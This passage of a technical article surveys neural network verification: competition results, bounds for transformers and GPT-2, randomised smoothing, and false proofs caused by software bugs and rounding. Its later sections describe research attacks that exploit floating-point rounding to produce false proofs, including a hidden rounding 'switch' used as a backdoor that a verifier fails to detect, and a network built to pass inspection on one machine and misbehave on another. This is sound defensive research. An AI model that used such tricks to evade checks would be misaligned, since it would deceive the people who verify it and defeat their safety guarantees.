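Widening the network raised ordinary accuracy in all three pairs. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the proved share fell from 66.04% to 60.28%, but the number of timeouts more than doubled, from 658 to 1,433. If most of the images that timed out are robust, the wide network is better in both ordinary accuracy and robustness. Subtracting the proved and undecided shares from the ordinary accuracy leaves about 10.9% of images with counterexamples for the standard network and 10.8% for the wide one, so the difference in verified accuracy may come entirely from how long the proofs take.

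The loss of ordinary accuracy is larger than the difference between any two of these designs. Good CIFAR-10 classifiers trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of ordinary photographs correctly, though they are usually much larger networks. The standard design here reaches 83.54% when trained for ε = 2/255 and 57.19% for 8/255. At the larger ε, the network gets more than four in ten unaltered photographs wrong, and the verifier can prove robustness for only about a third of the test set. This is a poor trade-off for most uses, but it makes more sense when a small network has a narrow task and a guarantee is worth some errors.

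The competition used 60 of these problems. For each network, Kaulen drew two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that had taken it 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken it 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60, producing 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. The basic tool, SuperSimple, also found 11 counterexamples but produced no proofs.

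### How large a network can be

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. The ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 parameters, but the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty, so the VGG-16 result isn't necessarily a breakthrough in scale.

The number of neurons that the allowed changes make unstable matters more. If only one pixel can change, most neurons in a large network barely change and stay either on or off throughout the perturbation set, so the verifier can treat them as linear. The VGG-16 claims range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel, and the attacker's freedom depends on both the number of pixels and the size of the change. A proof for a few pixels isn't evidence that the same verifier could handle the whole photograph at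 ε = 8/255.

Memory also limits verification. The network's weights and the large tables of coefficients that the backward pass stores normally have to fit on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calculates that one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. The newest GPU on offer in the competition has 24 gigabytes. The paper studies how to spread the work over several GPUs, using methods that developers already use to train large models.

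The earlier proof that the search must end doesn't apply to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, so the network becomes linear once every ReLU is set to on or off. A transformer doesn't, because its attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and then apply softmax, which uses exponentials and division.

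A verifier can still bound these operations. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes how to bound the product inside an attention layer above and below by linear functions, much as the triangle relaxation bounds a ReLU. α,β-CROWN can also split the input ranges of functions other than ReLUs, which tightens the bounds.

The vision transformers in the competition were small, with two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters. They classified only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The proposers had also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with an operation that is easier to verify. At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 claims within 100 seconds each and did not settle the other 77. Another entrant, ACT, reported all 200 as proved. Those results are hard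 to check because the proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) says that the best verifiers are usually sound but incomplete on large networks.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) shows how researchers can work within this constraint. It finds the largest change for which it can prove a claim about a transformer, then uses PGD to find a change that breaks the claim. The true threshold lies between the two. On a toy ReLU network, where an exact solver could check the result, the incomplete method found the exact threshold. The paper warns that this accuracy doesn't carry over to the transformer, where no exact solver is available and only the gap between proof and attack indicates how loose the bounds are.

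The largest language model in this line of work is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its bounds to the full 124-million-parameter version and tries to prove that a small change to the input leaves the model's choice of next token (a word or part of a word) unchanged. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and computing the exact sensitivity of all their scores takes too much computation, so the method examines a selection of them closely. The paper tests 50 examples at each ε. Larger values of ε would first require a tighter limit on how fast the model's internal values can change.

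A proof of this kind covers only one token after one input. A claim about a whole answer would have to cover a long series of tokens, each chosen using the ones before it. Bounds also take more computation for longer texts. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* reports that, in one experiment with small recurrent text classifiers, a single backward bound took 160 to 181 seconds on four processor threads. Branch and bound on an image classifier may compute thousands of bounds for one claim.

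### When to stop a run

A verifier that has been running for ten minutes may finish in the next second or need another century. The share of regions it has verified doesn't reliably predict the time left, because the remaining regions may be much harder. The usual solution is a fixed time limit, which is simple, but every run that won't finish in time still uses the full limit.

Kaulen, Matthias König and Holger Hoos proposed a more flexible rule in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification* (2025). They train a model to predict during a run whether the verifier will finish within the time limit. If the model predicts a timeout, they stop the run and spend the time on other inputs.

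A perfect predictor that stopped each of the 2,994 failed runs after 100 seconds would have saved about 750 of the 832 hours. A real predictor sometimes stops a run that would have produced a proof. This lowers the verified accuracy, but the figure remains a valid lower bound because a stopped run counts as undecided.

How long to run a verifier depends on how the result will be used. A researcher comparing dozens of training methods can accept a few more undecided images to get much shorter runs. Someone who must approve one network for an aircraft has better reason to run the verifier on a single claim for days, or to divide the claim into smaller ones by hand.

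A list of the claims that timed out is also worth keeping, because later verifiers may settle them. Reluplex timed out on property 7 of the ACAS Xu networks in 2017, but in 2026 three verifiers each settled it in less than two minutes.

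## Randomised smoothing: a certificate obtained from samples

Testing a network on a finite number of inputs can refute a robustness claim, but it can prove one only with extra knowledge about the untested inputs. The first section gave one example of such knowledge, a known limit L on how fast the scores can change. Randomised smoothing gets a similar limit from noise that the tester adds, and it works on far larger classifiers than complete verifiers can usually handle.

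### Covering the box with a grid

Eleven evenly spaced tests and a limit on the slope proved that the earlier one-input network with c = 4 is robust. The same argument works with more inputs. Let L now be a number such that the margin changes by at most Lt when no input changes by more than t. If we fill the box with a grid of test points slightly less than 2m/L apart, and the margin is at least m at every one of them, it can't fall to zero anywhere in between.

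The sides of the box are 2ε long, so the grid needs about εL/m points along each side, or (εL/m)^d points for d inputs. If εL/m = 10, that is 10⁵ points for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, which a computer can test quickly. For the 784 inputs of an MNIST image it is 10⁷⁸⁴, and halving L would still leave about 10⁵⁴⁸. With this many inputs, the count becomes practical only when εL/m falls below 1, because a single test at the centre is then enough.

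Researchers can design networks to have a small L. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds image classifiers from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. Their weight matrices only rotate or reflect, so the layers' limits multiply to 1 instead of a huge number. One run of the network then gives the margin, and dividing the margin by its limit gives a radius within which the answer can't change. On ImageNet, the paper's 2-billion-parameter networks are correct and provably robust for 41.2% of images at radius 36/255 and for 22.4% at radius 1. The design reduces accuracy, and the network for radius 1 classifies only 41.0% of unaltered images correctly.

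These radii use ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. At radius 1, an attacker can change one colour value by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A box with ε = 8/255 allows a change of 8 steps in all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 12.

### A majority vote under noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a known limit without restricting the network's design. They build a second classifier from any existing one. The second classifier makes many copies of an image and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every colour value in each copy. It then runs the original classifier on all the copies and returns the most common result.

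Suppose the original classifier answers "ship" on at least a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then answers "ship" for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a value must be for a share p of a normal distribution to lie below it. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2 for p = 0.977.

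Suppose an attacker changes the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too, but the original classifier stays the same. We know only that this classifier answers "ship" on a share p of the old cloud. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier with this property would answer "ship" least often on the new cloud. It has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and answers "ship" only on the side that the cloud is moving away from. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, so even for this classifier, "ship" keeps its majority until the attacker has moved the image that far.

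We therefore don't have to find the attacker's best change by sampling. The calculation covers every change and every possible classifier, and we need samples only to estimate p. Cohen and colleagues also point to a later result that connects this to the grid argument. It shows that Φ⁻¹ of the share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. This is a Lipschitz limit, and we know it exactly because we chose σ.

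Smoothing removes the hidden counterexample in the earlier one-input network with c = 6. The network's margin is zero or negative only between about 0.683 and 0.717. With σ = 0.5, about 1% of the noisy copies of x = 0 land there, so p is 0.99 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The smoothed classifier is therefore robust on the whole interval from −1 to 1. The original network misclassifies x = 0.7, but the region of wrong answers is so narrow that the network still classifies about 97% of that point's noisy copies correctly, and the majority vote is correct.

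### Estimating the share

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run the original classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common answer.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count how often that answer comes up.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p, chosen so that the true share is at least this high with 99.9% confidence.
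4. If the bound is above one half, report the answer and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies give "ship". The lower bound on p is about 0.989, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.145. If 990 out of 1,000 copies give "ship", the observed share is the same, but the lower bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

The number of samples also limits the radius that can be certified. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. With a million copies, all given the same label, the radius would still be only about 4.35σ. Large radii therefore need a large σ, but more noise makes the image harder to classify. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, ordinary accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

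*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reduces this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. The proof would fail if an attacker could change σ, so a second smoothed classifier chooses σ and supplies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. Either classifier's vote could produce a false certificate, so each gets half of the permitted error probability. On ImageNet, the method improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by 17.1%.

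### Results on ImageNet

The table gives the share of ImageNet test images for which the smoothed classifier was correct and the procedure certified at least the stated ℓ2 radius. All three sources used 99.9% confidence per image.

| Source | Test images | Noisy copies | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
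| Lei and colleagues, January 2025 | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, September 2025 | 100 | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Most of the improvement comes from original classifiers that handle noise better. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to recognise noisy images directly. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model and train the classifier to cope with bad cleaning. The guarantee still holds because the cleaner and the classifier together count as the original classifier. (Some of the failed defences described earlier also cleaned images, but they came without such a guarantee.)

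The 64% in the last row comes from only 100 test images, so its statistical error is about nine points either way. Results for the same method can also differ between papers. Hedayatnia and colleagues list 54% at radius 1 for a diffusion-based method from 2022, while Lei and colleagues measured 41.4% when they ran it with a classifier the size of their own. Even so, these figures are well above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues proved at radius 1 without sampling.

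We can roughly compare smoothing with complete verification on CIFAR-10, because the box with ε = 2/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.44. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 test images at radius 0.5, which covers that whole box and many changes outside it. The best verified accuracy for this box in the earlier comparison of 2026 networks was 65.08%. Smoothing is therefore competitive at this ε, though it gives a different kind of guarantee. The box with ε = 8/255 would need a radius of 1.74, but the largest CIFAR-10 radius in Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison was 1.

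Running the network on so many samples takes time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. Lei and colleagues tested a diffusion-based method that took 52 minutes for a single image, while the smaller of their own two networks took 6 seconds with 10,000 copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing.

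### How the guarantee differs from a complete proof

A smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may have a counterexample right next to the image. Anyone who wants the guarantee must therefore use the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for every prediction. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 noisy copies. It abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain more often by changing an image so that the vote is nearly tied, even within the certified radius.

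The certificate can also be wrong by chance. At 99.9% confidence per image, up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be false on average. These errors come only from the noise that the tester draws, which an attacker can't influence. To be 99.9% sure that all 50,000 certificates are correct, we can allow each an error probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸. This reduces the largest radius with 100,000 copies only from 3.81σ to 3.57σ.

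The bigger limitation is that failing to certify an input does not show that the classifier is vulnerable there. Suppose "ship" wins 45% of the votes and no other class wins more than 10%. The procedure above abstains because 45% is below one half, but a version of the theorem that also uses the runner-up's share shows that the smoothed classifier is robust within 0.58σ. Even that radius assumes the worst classifier consistent with the two shares, and the real one may be much more robust. More samples improve the estimates of the shares but provide no other information about the network, so the method stays incomplete however long it runs. A complete verifier can avoid this limitation because it uses the network's weights.

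### Bounds on the share of bad inputs

Sampling can also be used more simply, to limit how much of the box counterexamples could fill. If 100,000 inputs drawn at random from the box all have a positive margin, we can be 99.9% confident that counterexamples fill less than 0.007% of it. The formula is the same as for a unanimous vote. SobolBox, the search tool discussed earlier, returns "holds" without giving even this kind of bound.

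Conformal prediction reaches a similar result by ranking. A verifier draws 999 random inputs, for example, and records the lowest margin among them. A new random input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so its margin has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being lower than the recorded one. This requires no knowledge of the network's structure. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, includes a method based on conformal prediction alongside its exact methods. The NNV team explains in its 2025 competition entry, reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, that this method scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues list a similar option in n2v, NNV's new Python successor.

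A small share of counterexamples is reassuring if inputs in the box arrive at random, as with sensor noise. It is much less reassuring if an attacker chooses the input, because the attacker needs only one counterexample. In the earlier ten-input network with c = 0.6, counterexamples fill about one part in 2 × 10¹⁷ of the box. The network would pass the sampling test almost every time, and the bound of 0.007% would be correct, but an attacker could still use a counterexample. Smoothing also relies on a share, but that share determines the smoothed network's answer, so a tiny region of errors can't change it.

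Other methods average over images instead of over the changes to one image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of the smoothing procedure with a quick test calibrated on a sample of ordinary images. In one ImageNet experiment at radius 0.14, the certification step needed one run of the network instead of 1,950, plus 50 runs to choose the label. The quick test approved 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. It guarantees that an attacker who may change every image within the radius can get a changed answer approved for at most 5% of images on average. But the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular image or class, so an attacker who can also choose which image to alter may succeed more often.

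## Proofs that turned out false: software bugs and rounding errors

Complete verifiers have returned "proved" for claims that have a counterexample, both because of bugs in their code and because computers round most of the numbers they calculate. These errors are different from those of a smoothing certificate, which may be false by chance, with a probability that the tester chooses. A complete verifier's result has no such probability attached, because its method is a mathematical proof.

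### Bugs in well-known verifiers

In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every claim in a set about small vision transformers, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. According to Zhou and colleagues, these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in the way Marabou used an external solver. The results alone did not reveal this, since a tool may return proofs where its rivals time out simply because it is better.

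The SoundnessBench benchmark exposes such errors because any "proved" result on a problem with a planted counterexample is false. Zhou and colleagues found false proofs on five of its 26 networks. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the table gives the number of false proofs when the tool split neurons and, in brackets, the number when it split inputs.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2023 version) |
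|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 (6) | 9 (3) | 0 |
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Marabou's 2023 version returned false proofs on 29 (14%) of the benchmark's 206 hidden counterexamples. Its 2024 version returned none, but it can't handle vision transformers. PyRAT also returned none.

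Zhou and colleagues traced the α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT errors to auto_LiRPA, a library both tools use to compute bounds. The library mishandled some average-pooling layers, which slide a window over their inputs and output the average at each position. Its code for these layers was correct only when the stride, the distance the window moves each time, equalled the window's width, and it gave no warning when the two differed.

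For example, averaging the row 0, 1, 1, 0 with a window of two and a stride of one gives 0.5, 1 and 0.5. A stride of two gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the highest average drops from 1 to 0.5. Bounds computed with the wrong stride can be valid for a network with that stride but wrong for the network the user wants to verify.

The developers of auto_LiRPA used the SoundnessBench problems to fix the bug, and both verifiers have adopted the corrected version. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems.

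α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, so checking one tool's result with the other could have produced the same false proof twice on the two pooling networks. Agreement between two verifiers is much weaker evidence when they share the code that computes the bounds. SuperSimple, the competition's baseline tool, also uses auto_LiRPA.

One quick test for bugs is to run the real network on some inputs from the region and compare each neuron's value with the range the verifier computed for it. A value outside its range proves the range is wrong. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, one of the 2026 entrants, includes a check of this kind. The test has the same limitation as an adversarial attack, since it can reveal a bug but can't show that there are none.

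### Why the order of additions matters

Verifiers usually prove claims about a network that calculates with real numbers, but the network people run uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can store.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, so that the next number it can store after 1,000 is 1,010. We ask it to add 1,000, 4 and −1,000:

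- (1,000 + 4) − 1,000: the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, so the result is 0.
- (1,000 − 1,000) + 4: the first sum is exactly 0, so the result is 4.

Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens with larger numbers. In single precision, which many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0 instead of 1.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the software and hardware. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, adds up the parts at the same time and then combines the results. Because rounding errors depend on the order, two machines can compute different scores from the same weights and image. The difference is usually so small that it changes the answer only when the margin is very close to zero.

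### Counterexamples to verified images

An attacker can look for inputs where the margin is that small. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this against MIPVerify, a complete verifier that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake built on the mixed-integer method described earlier. They trained one small network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. From each test set they drew 32 images at which MIPVerify had proved the network robust, with ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

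The attack first darkened each image by multiplying all its pixel values by the same factor, searching for a factor at which the verifier could only just prove robustness. Such a factor exists whenever enough darkening makes the network non-robust, because the smallest margin in the box changes continuously and must pass through values slightly above zero. The attack then used the verifier to find the point in the box with the smallest margin. Starting from that point, it changed small patches of pixels at random, by at most 2 × 10⁻⁷, until rounding errors pushed the margin below zero.

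They repeated this for five ways of running the network, all available in the PyTorch software library. The table shows how many of the 32 images in each set had both a proof of robustness and a counterexample.

| How the network ran | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
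| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Of these, 32 used the Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors. In most of the failed cases, MIPVerify had timed out before it found a point with a small enough margin, or its arithmetic differed too much from the network's. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the starting margin was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of those, the margin was already negative before any random changes, because the verifier and the running network computed different values for it.

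About a quarter of the cases had a counterexample, but ordinary proofs don't fail at this rate, because Jia and Rinard adjusted every image until its smallest margin was almost zero, which would rarely happen by chance. The largest margin that their random changes overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. If nobody has tampered with the network or the image, and the verifier's lower bound is well above that, rounding is unlikely to make the proof false.

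An incomplete verifier was safer here. CROWN, the bound method on which α,β-CROWN is based, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its lower bounds fall below the exact minimum, so it returns "proved" only when that minimum exceeds the robustness threshold by some margin.

This protection disappears if the attacker can also choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN returned a false proof under all five ways of running it. To save time, verifiers often merge consecutive layers into one when their ReLUs are always on. The merged weights are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they produce different rounding errors from the layers the network runs.

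### A switch hidden in the rounding

Jia and Rinard exploited tiny rounding differences near the decision boundary. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a network in which the difference is large. One neuron adds a huge number, its negative and 1. The correct result is 1, but a computer that adds the 1 to the huge number first gets 0. This result controls the rest of the network and determines which class it predicts on part of the input range.

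Zombori and colleagues' network has one input, between 0 and 1, and a few neurons. When it runs, it adds the 1 last and gets the correct sum. MIPVerify passes the problem to a general-purpose solver, which may rearrange the calculation in ways that are hard to predict. Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 versions of the network, combining 500 settings for one weight with 17 sizes for the huge number, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. All of them have counterexamples, but MIPVerify reported each time that none existed, whether it used Gurobi or either of two other solvers.

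A weight as large as 2⁵⁴ is easy to notice, so the researchers spread it over 20 or 50 layers, each with a moderate weight, so that only the product is huge. For products above 2⁵⁴, MIPVerify again returned a false proof every time. At exactly 2⁵⁴, it returned false proofs with all three solvers for between 92.3% and 98.7% of the networks, depending on the other settings.

Zombori and colleagues also added such a switch to an ordinary digit classifier as a backdoor, which lets an attacker change the network's answer by putting a hidden pattern in the input. The verifier's results for the classifier did not change. They suggest adding a very small random change to every weight before verification, so that the two huge numbers no longer cancel exactly, but they expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

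In this example the verifier's own arithmetic was wrong, but even a verifier with perfect arithmetic can prove a claim that holds for the network on paper and fails for the deployed one. Suppose it correctly computes the sum as 1 and proves the claim for that value. If the customer's hardware adds the 1 to the huge number first, the deployed network gets 0 and may answer differently. A supplier could even build a network that behaves well on the machine where an inspector tests it and badly on another. To rule this out, the verifier needs the order in which the deployed network performs its additions, which a standard network file doesn't specify.

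### When is a borderline counterexample valid?

Rounding also makes it harder to tell which verifier is right when they return conflicting results. The competition's organisers check by running the network on the counterexample, but in 2025 they found counterexamples that violated a claim on one machine and not on another.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results with and without a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, as described earlier for SobolBox. Four other tools also lost points under the tolerance:

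| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no incorrect results under either rule. The 51 additional errors in the table were all answers of "proved", but these proofs weren't necessarily wrong. If the smallest margin in a region is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the network is robust there and a proof is correct. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the input with that margin still counts as a counterexample. The two tools have then given correct answers to slightly different questions, and the one with the proof loses 150 points.

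The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie within the allowed region exactly, with no tolerance. They run the network on it with a fixed version of one program, on an ordinary processor, and there are three possible outcomes:

- **The output violates the claim exactly.** The tool gets its ten points, and any tool that returned "proved" has made an error.
- **The output comes within 10⁻⁴ of violating the claim.** The tool still gets ten points, but the result doesn't count against any other tool.
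- **Neither is true.** The counterexample is incorrect.

Under this rule, one tool can earn full points for a proof and another for a counterexample to the same claim. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference program also rounds its results, so its output isn't the true value for the real-number network. A different program might give a different answer in a very close case, but always using the same one at least makes the decision repeatable.

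### Wrong answers in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result in the main track in 2026. The table's last column gives each tool's incorrect results as a share of its answers, excluding timeouts and "unknown".

| Tool | Incorrect, or counterexample missing | Accepted answers | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 4.0% |
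| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | 0.9% |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 0.03% |

These counts combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, which are far less dangerous. Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, had a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. None of the counterexamples passed the check, but the organisers accepted 254 of Agate's proofs. Shriver has since fixed the bug. A user would notice this kind of error as soon as they ran the network on the supposed counterexample.

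A false proof is much harder to notice. Unless a problem's answer is known in advance, the organisers can detect one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same claim. That is why ACT's 200 vision-transformer proofs, mentioned earlier, don't count as errors, and why the number of false proofs in the table is a lower bound.

### Rounding in the safe direction

A verifier can avoid false proofs from rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. On the three-digit computer, 1,000 + 4 then becomes the range from 1,000 to 1,010, and subtracting 1,000 leaves the range from 0 to 10. This range contains both the exact result, 4, and the 0 that the computer gets when it rounds to the nearest number. The ranges become slightly wider, so a few proofs fail that would have succeeded in exact arithmetic.

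The protection covers the deployed network only if it adds numbers in the same order as the verifier. If the verifier computes (1,000 − 1,000) + 4, no rounding occurs and the range is just 4. A deployed network that computes (1,000 + 4) − 1,000 gets 0, which is outside that range. Jia and Rinard therefore ask the developers of such verifiers to list the ways of running a network for which their proofs hold. PyRAT's developers promise that it handles floating-point errors correctly on ordinary processors, but it can also use a graphics processor for large networks.

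A verifier can leave a safety buffer by proving the claim for ε = 0.1 and promising robustness only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee because nobody has shown how large the buffer must be. Requiring a minimum margin between the scores has the same weakness, since the network's designer can multiply the scores by ten million and enlarge the rounding errors with them. A buffer is still a sensible precaution for an ordinary network from a trusted source.

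Another option is to avoid rounding in the network itself. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as they stay small enough to store exactly. A quantised network restricts its weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps, so its sums can have this property too. A verifier can then reason about exactly the numbers that the deployed network computes. But researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust.

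A verifier can also analyse the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations, instead of a mathematical description of the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems in C for this approach and compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. The largest network has about 170,000 parameters.

### What a proof certificate contains

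Checking a mature verifier's entire code is impractical, but a much smaller program can check the proof certificates described earlier. Marabou's certificates use equations instead of inequalities. The next example, which is slightly larger than the one-input network, shows how they work.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues use a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs receive z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁. Their outputs are r₁ and r₂, and the network returns y = 2r₂ − r₁. To prove that y is always below 1.5, we assume that y is at least 1.5 and look for a contradiction.

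For each ReLU, let s = r − z be the difference between its output and its input. This is never negative, and it is zero when the ReLU is on. The interval bounds alone allow y to be as high as 2, so the verifier splits the second ReLU. In the half where it is off, r₂ = 0. In the half where it is on, s₂ = 0. The certificate then gives one multiplier for each equation in each half:

| Equation | Multiplier when the second ReLU is off | Multiplier when it is on |
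|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0 | 0 | −1 |
| x₂ − x₁ − z₂ = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| r₁ − z₁ − s₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r₂ − z₂ − s₂ = 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2r₂ − r₁ − y = 0 | 1 | 1 |

To check the "on" half, multiply each equation by its number and add them all up. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

x₂ − 4x₁ − s₁ + 2s₂ − y = 0.

But x₂ is at most 1, x₁ and s₁ are at least 0, s₂ is 0 and y is at least 1.5. So the left side is at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and can't be 0. In the "off" half, only the last equation remains, and its left side is at most −1.5. Both halves contradict the assumption, so y is always below 1.5.

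These numbers are called Farkas multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that they exist whenever a region's linear constraints contradict each other. The simplex method produces them as it runs, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

The verifier's rounding errors usually do not invalidate the proof. Suppose it stores the multiplier −2 as −1.9999. Some terms no longer cancel completely, but the left side is still at most −0.4999, so the contradiction remains. The checker, however, must do its own arithmetic exactly.

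Marabou's original checker was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors of its own. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that it accepts a certificate only if the constraints have no solution. On two sets of problems, it took on average between 4.56 and 4.76 times as long as the original verification and checking.

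Certificates can also be large. In this format, an ACAS Xu network has 605 equations: 305 for the weighted sums and 300 for the differences between the ReLUs' inputs and outputs. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits for an average proof of property 1. A certificate with 605 multipliers for each closed region would contain about 22 million numbers, or 180 megabytes at eight bytes each. Many of the multipliers would be zero, and the file could omit them to save space, but a real certificate may also have to justify tighter ranges that the verifier derived along the way.

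A certificate proves only that a list of equations and limits has no solution. If the verifier translates the network into the wrong equations, as a program with the average-pooling bug might, the certificate can be valid even though the claim about the network is false. The translation therefore needs its own check. The equations also assume exact real-number arithmetic, so the certificate doesn't cover rounding errors in the deployed network.

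Ladner and colleagues cite a growing body of research on such proofs, including work by NeuralSAT's developers. They describe mandatory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition, but for now a tool can earn full points for answering "proved" without supporting evidence.

### A verifier written by an AI model

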